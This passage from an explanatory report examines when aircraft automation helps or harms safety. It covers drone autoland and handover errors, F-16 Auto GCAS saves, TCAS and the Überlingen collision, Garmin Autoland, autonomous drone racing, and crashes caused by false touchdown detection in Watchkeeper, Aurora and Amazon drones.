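People still had plenty of opportunities to make mistakes with the Gray Eagle, even though they did not have to land it. Koch (2021), in *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Safety*, attributes an average of 41 percent of Gray Eagle accidents over five years to human error, compared with 36 percent for the Predator. Koch's figure includes less serious accidents. The share of accidents caused by human error can also stay high while their number falls, if accidents from other causes fall equally fast.

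### The Reaper before and after

The MQ-9 Reaper should offer a cleaner test because the Air Force flew the same aircraft before and after adding automatic takeoff and landing. In 2021, Trimble reported in *USAF MQ-9s Ready For Autoland, Takeoff Upgrade* that operational squadrons would receive the system in 2022. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the Air Force had more Reaper accidents in 2023 than in any year for a decade.

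That count is weak evidence about automatic landing because it does not separate automatic landings from manual ones or adjust for hours flown. It includes an engine failure over Africa and the death of a contractor who walked into a propeller during a ground test. Some crews also kept landing by hand until 2025, so no single date marks the switch to automatic landing.

The landing in the Kanoya accident counts as manual, although the pilot had planned an automatic landing and took over only because the aircraft was too high. If pilots take over whenever an approach looks bad, manual landings will include more of the difficult approaches, and automatic landing will look safer than it is.

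### Errors at the handover

Automatic control changes the mistakes a crew can make. Koch describes a crew that forgot to load terrain data into the control station, and the aircraft flew into the ground. Another crew entered the lost-link settings incorrectly and did not point an antenna at the ground station. Their aircraft ran out of fuel and ditched.

On 11 February 2024, a Reaper crew in Africa made an error that would hardly have been possible in a manual takeoff. The pilot engaged the automatic system, which set the engine to full power. The next step on the checklist was to push the pilot's own throttle to 100 percent, so that the settings would match when he took control. He left it at idle. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pilot Errors Led to $25 Million Loss of MQ-9 Drone in Africa* gives the sequence:

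| Seconds after takeoff | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | The aircraft leaves the runway at full power. |
| 21 | The pilot turns off the automatic system, and engine power falls towards idle. |
| Just over 30 | The sensor operator asks why the aircraft is climbing slowly. |
| 39 | The last point at which adding power would probably have saved the aircraft, according to a simulator test. |
| 43 | The pilot commands full throttle. |
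| 44 | The aircraft hits the ground. |

The pilot had 18 seconds to add power and took 22. Investigators thought 18 seconds should have been enough, and said he should have analysed the problem before making an emergency radio call. Eighteen seconds is ample time to respond to an obvious failure, but this crew had to work out what was wrong, and the sensor operator thought something mechanical had failed.

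The investigators also criticised the decision to turn off the automatic system at such a low altitude. More height would have given the pilot more time. He had broken no rule, and his squadron was used to switching it off at low altitude because aircraft at its home base had to turn soon after takeoff.

In a manual takeoff, the aircraft will not accelerate unless the throttle is forward. With the automatic system on, the lever had no effect until the pilot took over, so the aircraft flew normally despite the mistake. As at Kanoya, the aircraft could have kept flying if it had held its own power setting until the pilot's lever matched it.

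Control can also pass to the wrong person. On 19 November 2021, two pilots were testing automatic takeoffs and landings on an Astus II drone in South Africa's Western Cape. One sat in a container with the main controls, and the other, the safety pilot, stood beside the runway with a hand-held transmitter. They could talk over an intercom, but only one could control the aircraft at a time.

According to the Accident and Incident Investigations Division's *Limited Accident Investigation Report* (2022), the drone swung left and drifted off the centreline during the flare, at about 5 feet. The safety pilot switched to manual control to go around, and the drone began to respond. About a second later, the pilot in the container switched to a different mode, also to go around. This mode raised the nose but did not control the bank. The safety pilot's inputs stopped working, a light crosswind carried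 the drone further left, and its wingtip hit some shrubs, which flipped it over.

Both pilots reacted quickly and chose the same manoeuvre. A slower second pilot might have noticed that the first had already acted. The investigators blamed the conflicting inputs and listed poor communication and the crosswind as contributing factors. Earlier in the flight, the drone had lost its differential GPS correction and fallen back on a less accurate position. The loss of correction might explain the first drift, but the investigators, who relied on information from those involved, did not list it as a cause.

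### A comparison that would settle the question

These records support a narrower claim than Young's. Automatic landing probably prevents some landing accidents, because it removes late flares and the effect of the satellite delay. In a fleet like the early Predator's, that would prevent up to about a sixth of aircraft losses, minus any aircraft that crews lose at the handover. Nobody has published the figures needed to measure the net effect.

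A good comparison would use one type of drone at the same bases, in the same period and under the same wind limits. It would count accidents per landing instead of per flight hour, since a 20-hour flight has only one landing. It would also classify each landing by the method planned at the start of the approach, so an approach like the one at Kanoya would count as automatic even though a pilot took over.

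Serious accidents are so rare that comparing the safety of hand and automatic landings would take a very long time. If hand landings caused serious damage once in 2,000 attempts and automatic landings once in 4,000, the Air Force would need about 94,000 landings of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

Analysts could get an answer much sooner by comparing vertical speed at touchdown, because every landing produces a measurement. If that speed typically varies by 1.5 feet per second from one landing to the next, about 140 landings of each kind would be enough to detect an average difference of half a foot per second. The Air Force already analyses recorded data from about 22,000 flights a month by manned and unmanned aircraft, according to the U.S. Army Combat Readiness Center. Touchdown speeds would not reveal handover errors such as a throttle left at idle,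 so analysts would have to count those separately, including the ones the crew corrected in time.

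## When does an aircraft do better by acting without its pilot?

An aircraft does better by acting without its pilot when the pilot cannot respond in time, its sensors can measure the danger, and the same escape manoeuvre works nearly every time. The best example is a system on the F-16 fighter that pulls the aircraft up just before it would hit the ground. Systems that prevent mid-air collisions usually leave the manoeuvre to the pilot, who often flies it late or wrongly. Software has landed an aircraft in a real emergency only once.

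### Why warnings did not stop F-16s from hitting the ground

In a "controlled flight into terrain", a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. The U.S. Air Force had 34 such accidents with F-16s between 1992 and 2004, and 24 people died, according to DefenceTalk's *Partnership refines, integrates life-saving auto collision avoidance technology* (2012). Some pilots crash this way because they lose track of which way is up or concentrate on a target for too long. Others pass out in a hard turn, when the forces on the body drain blood from the brain. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* attributes 26 percent of aircraft losses but 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths to these accidents. The share of deaths is probably higher because a pilot who does not see the ground coming does not eject.

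Engineers first tried to prevent accidents by warning pilots. Amy Burns, who managed the collision-avoidance programme at the Air Force Research Laboratory, told Air Force Magazine that the F-16 had received six different warning systems without any change in its accident rate per flight hour. An unconscious pilot cannot respond to a warning. The warnings also sounded too early, which annoyed pilots so much that some ignored them or switched the systems off.

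### The last moment for a pull-up

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, flies the recovery itself. Before takeoff, the pilot loads a digital map of the terrain. In flight, satellite and inertial navigation tell the software where the aircraft is, and it repeats four steps:

1. It takes the highest points of the terrain ahead and draws them as a profile.
2. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now.
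3. It compares that path with the profile.
4. If the path touches the profile, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g, or five times the force of gravity, until the aircraft is clear of the terrain.

The height that a pull-up needs depends on speed and dive angle. If the wings are already level and the speed stays constant, it is roughly:

height lost = v²(1 − cos γ) ÷ 4g

Here v is the speed, γ (gamma) is the dive angle and g is the acceleration due to gravity. The figure is 4g because gravity cancels about one of the five. For an F-16 at 450 knots:

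| Dive angle | Height lost in the pull-up | Height lost for each second of delay |
|---|---|---|
| 10 degrees | 70 ft | 130 ft |
| 30 degrees | 600 ft | 380 ft |
| 60 degrees | 2,240 ft | 660 ft |

No single alarm altitude suits all three dives. An alarm set at 2,240 feet would sound throughout an ordinary low-level flight, while one set at 600 feet would sound far too late in a steep dive. Auto GCAS therefore uses the time left rather than altitude. The F-22's managers adopted the automatic recovery but chose to trigger it at a preset altitude instead of using the terrain map. A preset altitude is simpler but has the same problem as the alarm.

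To find out how late the software should act, test pilots flew towards the ground at many dive and bank angles. Burns said they did not want to get closer than about 1.5 seconds "from impact". He must have meant 1.5 seconds before the last moment when a pull-up would work, because an F-16 in the 60-degree dive is less than 1,000 feet up 1.5 seconds before it hits the ground, too low for a 5 g pull-up to save it.

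The designers set Auto GCAS to act when between 0.25 and 0.8 seconds remain. An alert pilot diving on purpose will already have pulled up by then, so the software rarely interrupts a deliberate dive. A pilot who has not pulled up by then is very unlikely to do so in time.

Sensors cannot measure whether a pilot means to dive, and a strafing run looks much like the start of a crash. The warnings could not solve this problem. The software avoids it by waiting to act until no pilot would choose to keep diving, when it no longer needs to know what the pilot intends.

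Acting this late leaves little room for error. In the 60-degree dive, a quarter of a second corresponds to 165 feet, so a map or position error larger than that could use up the whole margin. During testing, the developers adjusted the altitude buffers to increase protection while reducing needless recoveries. They had flown more than 2,000 automatic recoveries by 2010.

The pilot keeps authority throughout. Before the software takes over, chevrons converge on the head-up display and a voice or tone sounds. The pilot can end the recovery at any time or switch the system off. A conscious pilot can also pull harder than the software does, as did the first pilot it saved, who pulled 7 g during a steep strafing attack in late 2014. A disoriented pilot who knows that something is wrong can start a recovery with a separate control.

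### A student who woke up over Arizona

On 5 May 2016, a foreign student pilot with the Arizona Air National Guard was practising air combat in an F-16. His instructor, Major Luke O'Sullivan, was flying another. Thuloweit reports what happened, largely in the student's words, in *416th FLTS testers meet with Auto GCAS survivor*.

The student rolled his F-16, began to pull and followed his instructor, O'Sullivan, with his eyes. Pilots under high g usually notice their vision narrowing before they pass out, but he noticed nothing before he lost consciousness. The F-16 dived with nobody flying it, and O'Sullivan called "recover" over the radio several times.

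The student's first memory is of hearing that call. He opened his eyes, was confused for "one second", saw the ground coming very fast and pulled back on the stick. By then Auto GCAS had activated and rolled the aircraft upright.

That second of confusion is longer than the time Auto GCAS leaves, which is at most 0.8 seconds. If the student had opened his eyes when the software acted, and had been on his own, he would have pulled up too late. O'Sullivan had recognised the danger earlier and chosen the right response, but he could only talk to an unconscious pilot.

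A radio call can sometimes wake an unconscious pilot in time. On 8 December 2025, a Taiwanese pilot passed out in an F-16 without Auto GCAS and fell from 20,000 feet to 6,000. NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, says he woke after repeated calls from his wingman and flew home. He could recover because he had started high enough to still have height left when he woke.

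### How many pilots has it saved?

The latest dated count of pilots and aircraft saved by automatic ground collision avoidance is "at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16 aircraft". The head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli subsidiary gave that figure on 2 December 2026, according to JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014, and Popular Science's *Two fighter pilots passed out over Nevada last year* gave 11 and 10 in 2021. The simplest explanation for the differences is that each organisation last updated its page after a different save. All three counts have one more pilot than aircraft, presumably because one of the F-16s had two people in it.

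Calling an incident a save requires judging that the pilot would otherwise have crashed. The Air Force Safety Center told Popular Science how it made that judgement for two 2020 saves. The pilots passed out at 15,800 and 17,000 feet, and the software took over about 2,600 and 4,000 feet above the ground. Both pilots woke during the pull-up and helped, but the Safety Center concluded that their actions alone would have come too late.

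In 2012, the Air Force expected Auto GCAS to save 14 F-16s and 10 people over the remaining life of the fleet. It has already saved more than 10 people. The Air Force Research Laboratory says the system can prevent 98 percent of ground collisions, but that figure describes what the design could prevent, not a measured fall in the crash rate. Comparing ground collisions per flight hour before and after 2014 would provide better evidence, because it would also count any crashes the system failed to prevent.

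The F-35 has carried Auto GCAS since 2019, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory. In September 2026, Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reported that the Navy would start installing it on two more types of jet.

### Collision warnings and the five-second pilot

On airliners, TCAS (the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System) works on the same principle but normally leaves the flying to the pilots. It sends radio signals to nearby aircraft and uses their replies to calculate how soon they will come too close. It first announces the traffic so that the crew can look for it. If the danger continues, it issues an instruction to climb or descend, called a resolution advisory, usually 15 to 35 seconds before the aircraft would be closest. When both aircraft carry TCAS, the two units exchange messages so that one crew gets an instruction to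 climb and the other to descend.

TCAS is designed for a pilot who responds in 5 seconds, accelerates up or down at a quarter of a g, and then holds a vertical speed of 1,500 feet per minute. If the advisory comes 25 seconds before the closest approach, this pilot climbs or descends about 460 feet by the time the aircraft pass, while one who takes 10 seconds to respond moves about 335 feet. Each second of delay reduces that distance by 25 feet, which is tolerable because the other aircraft is moving away too.

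A wrong response reduces separation much more. Two aircraft gain about 920 feet of separation in those 25 seconds if one climbs and the other descends, but none if both descend at the same rate.

Pilots often don't give the prompt, strong response that the collision-avoidance system TCAS is designed around. James Kuchar and Ann Drumm, researchers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, reported in 2007 that only 13 percent of the pilot responses they examined met that standard. In 63 percent, the pilot moved in the right direction but too slowly or too gently, and in 24 percent the pilot moved in the opposite direction. TCAS issues many advisories to aircraft that would have missed each other anyway, so the 24 percent figure doesn't measure how often aircraft nearly collided. A pilot who can see the other aircraft may also decide that the instruction is unnecessary. But that pilot may be looking at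 the wrong aircraft, and cannot see which way the other crew has been told to go.

### Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev Tu-154 airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were flying at 36,000 feet over southern Germany on crossing paths. The Zurich controller responsible for both was working alone at two workstations, and maintenance had disabled part of the system that should have warned him of the conflict. Germany's accident investigators reconstructed the last minute before the collision.

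| Seconds before the collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS on both aircraft announces nearby traffic. |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend. |
| 36 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction to the Tupolev. |
| 22 | TCAS tells the Boeing to descend faster. |
| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster. |
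| 0 | The aircraft collide at just under 35,000 feet. |

All 71 people on the two aircraft died, many of them children on a school trip.

The Boeing's crew began to follow TCAS about two seconds after the advisory, faster than the design requires. The Tupolev's crew heard the TCAS instruction to climb, and the co-pilot pointed it out, but they kept descending as the controller had told them. The controller did not know what TCAS had advised. Thirty-six seconds was ample time to follow either instruction, but the aircraft collided because one crew followed TCAS and the other followed the controller.

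The rules did not make clear enough whether pilots should follow TCAS or the controller. The investigators criticised them as incomplete and partly contradictory, and the Tupolev's manual gave its crew reason to put the controller first. In 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization made it explicit that a pilot must follow a TCAS advisory even if a controller says the opposite.

TCAS can reverse an advisory if one crew does not follow it, which here would have meant telling the Boeing to climb. But the version in use did not reverse advisories while two aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other in height, as these did while descending together. A later version corrects this.

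### Letting the autopilot follow the advisory

Airbus has connected TCAS to the autopilot, first on the A380 in 2009. If the autopilot is on when an advisory comes, it flies the climb or descent at the required rate while the pilots monitor it, and they can disconnect it to take over. This moves the pilot from in the loop to on the loop, and removes the five-second wait and the risk that a startled pilot will go the wrong way or pull too hard.

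An autopilot coupled to TCAS would not necessarily have prevented the Überlingen collision. It would have begun to climb, but a crew convinced that the controller was right could have disconnected it. Automatic control removes delays and slips, but everyone still needs to know in advance whether the crew should follow TCAS or the controller when the two conflict.

Fighters in mock combat have much less time than airliners to avoid a collision, and the Air Force Research Laboratory developed a system that acts without pilot input. The F-16s exchange data through the pods that record their training flights, and their computers jointly select one of nine manoeuvres and fly it at the last possible moment. In the manoeuvre called "maintain", the software locks the controls until the danger has passed. Air Force Magazine reports that collisions account for 24 percent of the F-16's operational losses.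 The system works only when both aircraft carry the equipment, so it is more suitable for training than for war.

Other air traffic also complicates automatic ground avoidance. Pulling up is always the right way to avoid a mountain, but it may put the aircraft in front of another one. The aircraft may also hit the mountain if it dives to avoid other traffic. The laboratory therefore had to combine the systems for avoiding the ground and other aircraft, and decide which command takes priority when they conflict.

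### Landing for a pilot who cannot

If the pilot is incapacitated and nobody else on board can fly, more time does not help, even if the aircraft has fuel for hours. Garmin, an electronics company, designed its Autoland system for this situation. The FAA first certified it in May 2020, for light aircraft.

A passenger can start Autoland by pressing a button, and it can also start by itself when the pilot stops using the controls (Walsh, 2026, *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft*). The software chooses an airport based on runways, distance, terrain, weather and fuel (Ryan, 2026, *Epic E1000 AX Autoland Earns FAA Certification*). It then flies there, lands, stops the aircraft and shuts down the engine. It also radios its plans to air traffic controllers so that they can clear other aircraft out of the way.

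Garmin's Autoland was first used from start to finish in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, according to a company spokesperson. A twin-engined Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers suddenly lost cabin pressure over Colorado. Autoland starts automatically after such a loss because thin air can impair a pilot's judgement before the pilot notices anything wrong. It took control, sent the tower a message that the aircraft would land in 19 minutes at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver, and landed safely at 2:20 pm. BNT's *За първи път автопилот самостоятелно приземи самолет*, a Bulgarian television report on the landing, quotes Garmin and the aircraft's operator, Buffalo River Aviation.

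However, the pilots were conscious throughout. Autoland had broadcast a radio message that the crew was incapacitated, but the operator later denied that they were, according to Dir.bg's *Автопилот за пръв път приземи самолет без човешка намеса*. The operator's chief executive, Chris Townsley, said the pilots had quickly put on oxygen masks and then decided to leave the system on. They were ready to take over "should the system have malfunctioned in any way", according to a company statement reported in SlashGear's *First Emergency 'Autoland'*.

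The landing therefore tested the system's flying, but not with an incapacitated pilot, the case for which Garmin built it, because two able pilots were there to correct a mistake. Their decision was still sensible, since they could not be sure how much the loss of pressure had affected them, and a lack of oxygen does not impair software. The false report of incapacitation did no harm here and may have helped, because controllers gave the aircraft priority. Software that infers a pilot's condition from a pressure sensor can get that condition wrong even when it should take control.

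More than 2,500 aircraft carried Autoland by October 2026, but Daleo (2026), in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*, counted only one real activation. That one success is too little to establish a success rate, because a system that failed in half of all real emergencies would still have a 50% chance of succeeding in its first. Most of the evidence that Autoland works therefore comes from test flights, where engineers choose the conditions.

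### Racing drones

Drone races compare human and machine more directly, because both fly the same kind of aircraft round the same course. A human racer wears goggles that show the view from the drone's camera. The autonomous drone navigates with onboard sensors and a computer.

In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023), a drone called Swift raced three human champions over three laps of a seven-gate indoor course. Its software had learned to fly by trial and error in a simulator, which the researchers corrected with data from real flights. The humans had a week to practise. Swift won 15 of the 25 races, and its best time, 17.47 seconds, was half a second faster than the best human time.

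Swift took 40 milliseconds to turn what it sensed into a command, compared with an average of 220 milliseconds for expert pilots. At 22 metres per second, about the top speed on that course, a drone travels 4 metres in the 180-millisecond difference. Reaction time explains only part of Swift's victory, though. It left the starting podium 120 milliseconds earlier on average, and gained most of the rest of its lead by accelerating harder and taking tighter turns. Swift could also sense its own acceleration, which the pilots could not do from the ground, but they had better cameras, which took four times as many pictures per second as Swift's.

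Swift lost 10 races, four because it hit the other drone, four because it hit a gate and only two because it was slower. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that a human who is well ahead can slow down to avoid a crash, whereas Swift flew just as hard whatever its opponent was doing. The humans could sometimes crash at full speed and carry on, but Swift was not trained to recover from a crash. A change in the lighting could also make its vision fail.

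Swift's developers had tuned it on their own course, using a motion-tracking system to measure its flights. The organisers of an April 2025 contest in Abu Dhabi allowed no such help. They chose the hall, the course and the drone, which had a single camera. The winning software, MonoRace, came from Delft University of Technology and beat three human world champions in successive knockout races (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, *MonoRace*, 2026). Its best time for two laps of 11 gates was 16.56 seconds, compared with 19.14 seconds for the fastest human in the knockout results.

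Crashes decided these races as much as speed did. The official results list no finishing time for any of the three humans who lost to MonoRace, or for MonoRace itself in the final. The Delft team trained several versions of the software and found that the faster ones were less reliable. The most reliable version completed only 88 percent of its 43 flights, although most of its failures came from development or hardware problems.

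A human won the next contest, in January 2026. MinChan Kim, a world champion from South Korea, raced an autonomous drone from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi in a best-of-nine final. ITWeb's *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight* (2026) reports that the final went to the last race. At 4–4, the drone hit a gate and could not recover, according to Khaleej Times' *بذكاء الإنسان وإصراره.. "مينتشان كيم" يهزم الطائرات ذاتية القيادة في أبوظبي*. Kim had often let it lead and waited for a mistake. Aisha Al Shehhi, a researcher on the losing team, said that the human's advantage was his ability to recover after a collision, and that unfamiliar light and turbulence from other drones could disrupt her team's aircraft. In a separate race between four autonomous drones, only one finished.

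### What a known course leaves out

A racing drone carries a map of the gates and their order. Live Science's *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots* says MonoRace had no preloaded map of the course, but Bahnam and colleagues describe using one to estimate the drone's position. The task is therefore to fly a known course as fast as possible. The races show that an onboard computer can do this at least as well as the best humans, and that its corrections stay accurate near the drone's physical limits.

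The races are useful evidence for some emergencies. Like a racing drone, a drone caught by a gust during the landing flare has a known path and only a moment to return to it. The races are much weaker evidence for an engine fire or a truck on the runway, where the pilot first has to notice something that is not on any map and then choose a new goal. The closest thing to an emergency in the races was a collision, and the humans handled it better.

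Failure is also less serious in drone races than on passenger flights, because a team can replace a broken drone and fly again. Software that finishes seven flights out of eight can win a championship, but an airline could not operate with that failure rate.

### What the successes have in common

Auto GCAS uses a terrain map stored in advance, and the same pull-up works whether the pilot is unconscious, disoriented or distracted. The software therefore does not need to diagnose the cause, which is the slowest part of a human response. The crew of the Qantas A380 did have to diagnose the problem, because the right response depended on damage that the sensors did not report.

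How much time is enough depends on who is available to fly. A fraction of a second is too short for any pilot, so Auto GCAS has to act alone. Nineteen minutes is plenty for a healthy pilot but doesn't help a passenger who cannot fly. An airliner's crew usually has enough time to follow a TCAS advisory, so the case for automating the response depends on how often crews get it wrong.

All of these systems also need to measure the danger reliably. On 6 January 2026, another Taiwanese F-16 without Auto GCAS disappeared off the island's east coast during a night flight. The pilot had reported a mission computer fault that kept him from seeing his flight path or altitude, according to FlightGlobal's *Taiwan urges faster Auto-GCAS installation after F-16V disappears*. The loss renewed demands for Auto GCAS, but Huang Yang-te, a former F-16 instructor, told NOWnews that the system takes its data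 from the same computer, so it could not have saved the pilot if that computer had failed.

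## When does automated action cause the accident?

Automated action causes an accident when software acts on a false reading, the action is dangerous in the real situation, and nobody can undo it in time. Several drones were wrecked when their software registered a landing while they were still flying, then cut the motors or pushed the nose down, as it would have on the ground.

### How software detects a touchdown

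A drone has to behave differently once it has landed. One that hovers must stop its propellers, and one with wheels may have to press its nosewheel onto the runway to steer. The software needs a signal to trigger these actions.

A squat switch is a contact on the landing gear that closes when the aircraft's weight presses on it. An accelerometer can register the jolt of landing, and an altimeter can measure height with a laser or radar. All three can give false readings, because rough ground breaks switches, vibration and turbulence jolt accelerometers, and rain or cloud can reflect a laser beam.

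The risk of falsely detecting a landing depends heavily on how the software combines the signals. Suppose each of two independent signals falsely indicates a landing on one flight in 1,000. The software will register a false landing on about one flight in 500 if either signal is enough, but on one in a million if both must agree. Requiring both also makes real landings easier to miss, because one sensor that fails to signal a landing can block detection.

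### Vibration stops eight motors

On 4 June 2019, Aurora Flight Sciences was testing an unmanned prototype of a passenger drone above a runway at Manassas, Virginia. Its engineers noticed gaps in the data and abnormal motor speeds, and the team decided to end the flight. The remote pilot commanded an automatic landing. The aircraft descended a little, then its eight lift motors went to idle and it dropped onto the runway.

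According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report*, the software switched to ground mode if the squat switches closed or if it detected a spike in "jerk", the rate at which acceleration changes. A touchdown produces a spike, but so does a fast vibration. For a steady vibration:

peak jerk = 2π × frequency × peak acceleration

A weak vibration can look like a firm landing when measured by jerk. A vibration of 0.1 g, repeated 30 times a second, has a peak jerk of about 19 g per second, while a touchdown that adds 1 g over a tenth of a second has an average jerk of 10 g per second.

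Aurora had based its acceleration threshold on earlier measurements. This time the airframe resonated, and the vibration at the flight controller briefly exceeded the threshold. One signal was enough to trigger the shutdown, so the squat switches could not prevent it. The aircraft also carried a radar altimeter, but the software did not use it to detect the ground in this test.

Ending the flight was sensible, but the automatic landing also put the aircraft into the mode in which a vibration could stop the motors.

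### Turbulence imitates a landing

Watchkeeper is a British Army surveillance drone that weighs up to half a tonne and lands itself. When its main wheels touch the runway, the aircraft jolts upwards and its nose begins to drop. The software looks for both effects with one test:

extra upward acceleration (m/s²) − pitch rate (degrees per second) > 7

The formula subtracts the pitch rate, which is negative when the nose drops, so a dropping nose increases the total. A jolt of 4 with the nose dropping at 4 degrees per second gives 8, which counts as a touchdown. But a nose dropping at 8 degrees per second with no jolt also gives 8, so a large enough value of one signal can replace the other.

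To guard against this, the software normally applies the test only within 1 metre of the runway. An exception to this limit contributed to the accident that destroyed Watchkeeper WK031 on 16 October 2014.

A civilian crew from UAV Tactical Systems was flying WK031 at West Wales Airport, according to Shephard Media's *Watchkeeper report details crash factors*. Thunderstorms were forecast. FlightGlobal reports that the crew feared a wet runway would disrupt the laser altimeters and make the software abort the landing. They selected "master override", which disables every automatic abort.

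With the override on, if an altimeter reading is suspect late in the approach, the software discards both laser altimeters and starts checking for touchdown at 20 metres, to allow for errors in the satellite height. At Watchkeeper's normal approach speed and angles, the last 20 metres take about 18 seconds, while the last metre takes little more than one second. Turbulence therefore had much longer to trigger a false detection of touchdown.

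The drone WK031's software registered a touchdown while the aircraft was still 10 to 15 feet up. It pushed the nose down to put weight on the nosewheel, and the drone dived into the ground. The crew's display showed that the drone had landed. They learned of the crash from a radio call, and only then tried to cut the engine.

### Rain brings down two delivery drones

On 16 December 2024, two of Amazon's MK30 delivery drones were flying in light rain at a test range in Oregon. One began its landing and shut off all six propellers at 217 feet. Four minutes later, the second did the same at 183 feet. Drawing on NTSB documents, SupplyChainBrain's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes*, a reprint of a Bloomberg report, attributes the shutdowns to false readings from lidar, which measures height with laser pulses. The readings indicated that the drones were on the ground.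 A recent software update had made the sensors more prone to such errors in rain.

The previous model, the MK27, had two squat switches as well as lidar, and its software confirmed a landing when two of the three sensors agreed. Amazon removed the switches from the MK30. Three people familiar with the drone told Bloomberg that a switch might have prevented the crashes.

Amazon called the report "misleading". Its spokesperson, Kate Kudrna, said it was irresponsible to assume that replacing one system with another would have prevented a past accident. She said Amazon had found ways to replicate the removed sensors, that the MK30 was safer than earlier models, and that regulators had reviewed the design.

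Kudrna has a point, because switches can fail too. But if the old voting rule worked as described, two open switches would have outvoted the lidar. Amazon's remedy also supports its critics on the main point, because the company says it now uses several sensor inputs so that one wrong lidar reading cannot cause a crash. The FAA approved changes to the height-sensing system in March 2025, and Amazon resumed flights.

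### Could a person have caught the falling drones?

Without air resistance, the time an object takes to fall from height h is:

t = √(2h ÷ g)

A free fall from 200 feet takes about 3.5 seconds. The first Amazon drone had 3.7 seconds before hitting the ground and the second had 3.4, or slightly less if they were already descending.

The available time is even shorter, because a falling drone also needs height to stop. If its propellers can produce thrust equal to twice its weight, it slows down at the same rate as it sped up, so they must be back at full power by the time it has fallen halfway to the ground. From 217 feet, that leaves 2.6 seconds for the person to respond, the command to reach the drone and the propellers to spin up. Airline pilots surprised by a stall took 4.1 seconds to make their first input.

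A person watching for a fault that might occur once in thousands of landings would probably be just as surprised. Even a conscientious supervisor therefore can't serve as a backup when a failure develops faster than they can respond.

The second Amazon drone is a harder case, because its operators had four minutes after the first crash, enough time to suspect the landing software and keep the drone in the air. But it would eventually have had to land, and waiting would have helped only if the rain stopped or the crew could land it without the lidar.

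In the WK031 accident, the crew had too little time and were also misinformed. Their display showed that the aircraft had landed because it relied on the same software that had wrongly detected the landing. A supervisor can catch a sensor error only with another source of information, such as a camera picture, a separate altimeter or a person beside the runway.

### Three approaches in cloud

The Army lost another Watchkeeper, WK006, on 2 November 2015 at Boscombe Down in southern England. This time the error was present for almost a minute before the software acted on it, and the crew had the authority to stop the landing.

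The Defence Safety Authority's *Service Inquiry Watchkeeper 006* (2016) reconstructs a drone's three approaches to an airfield covered by cloud below 100 feet. The drone was using satellite navigation because the ground equipment that normally guides the landing had failed.

At the start of each one, about 360 feet up, the software switched on two laser altimeters. The manufacturer listed their effective range as 50 metres (164 feet), so they were unlikely to detect the ground. Instead, they measured the distance to the cloud just beneath the drone and gave heights of less than a metre. The software then started its touchdown test.

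Before the first approach, the crew had followed their reference cards and switched off the ground-proximity abort, because cloud was known to trigger it. The software would still abort the landing if the drone did not begin rolling along a runway within 2.8 seconds after the test began. It correctly aborted the first two approaches, but the crew saw only the caution "land status timeout", which did not mention height.

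They discussed the problem with the officer who had authorised the flight, then selected master override. The drone began its third approach with no automatic aborts.

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 62.0 | At 362 feet, the laser altimeters read 0.34 and 0.94 metres, and the touchdown test opens. |
| 60.8 | The drone noses down to reach its glide path, and the software registers a touchdown, then a bounce. |
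| 59.2 | The 2.8-second limit expires, but the override prevents an abort. |
| 58.5 | At 325 feet, the software sets the drone's status to "on ground". |
| 22.5 | At 136 feet, the software rejects both laser altimeters but leaves the status unchanged. |
| 1.7 | At 23 feet, the flare begins, and the software moves straight on to its post-landing steps. |
| 1.5 | The tail surfaces push the nose down. |
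| 0 | The drone hits the runway 35 degrees nose-down. |

The nose had dropped at up to 12 degrees per second as the drone headed for its glide path, fast enough to pass the touchdown test without any upward jolt.

Nobody could have responded in the last 1.5 seconds, but the crew had 57 seconds to abort by hand after the software set the wrong status. They could still do this with master override on, and any abort reset the status to "in air". They also had two clues: the timeout caution appeared again, and the screen briefly showed "air jump", the software's term for a bounce. A bounce at more than 300 feet is impossible, but a crew would have needed to know the landing logic well to understand the message.

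The override was a poor choice for this situation. Thales, the manufacturer, recommended using it when another go-around might endanger people. WK006 had taken off with about 14 hours' endurance and had flown for less than five. Darkness was approaching, and the captain felt pressed to land before the crew's duty period ended, though about three hours of it remained. The cockpit recording contains no discussion of waiting for a gap in the cloud.

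The Defence Safety Authority nevertheless named the cloud, the use of the laser altimeters at that height and the flawed software logic as causes. The Register's *Poor software design led to second £1m Army spy drone crash* (2016) quotes the authority's head, Air Marshal Dick Garwood, who said that documents from the manufacturer, Thales, wrongly described Watchkeeper as an all-weather aircraft. Thales had restricted its own flights in cloud at West Wales since 2013 but had not told the Army's operators.

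The crew knew the drone was in cloud, hundreds of feet up. The software detected signs that something was wrong with the landing and twice abandoned it. Master override removed the software's protection without correcting the false height.

### An engine that would not slow down

In an Australian case, by contrast, software overrode the pilot. On 19 June 2020, a jet-powered test drone called Mephisto landed automatically at Bruhl Airfield in Queensland. Its pilot, standing near the runway with a hand-held controller, meant to switch off automatic mode and taxi it back to the hangar.

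The mode switch had three positions, two for "on" and one for "off". The pilot moved it one position instead of two, so the drone stayed in automatic mode. The turbine was slow to respond, and pilots usually pushed the throttle to 100 percent for several seconds to get the drone rolling. The pilot did the same, then tried to reduce power, but the engine kept accelerating.

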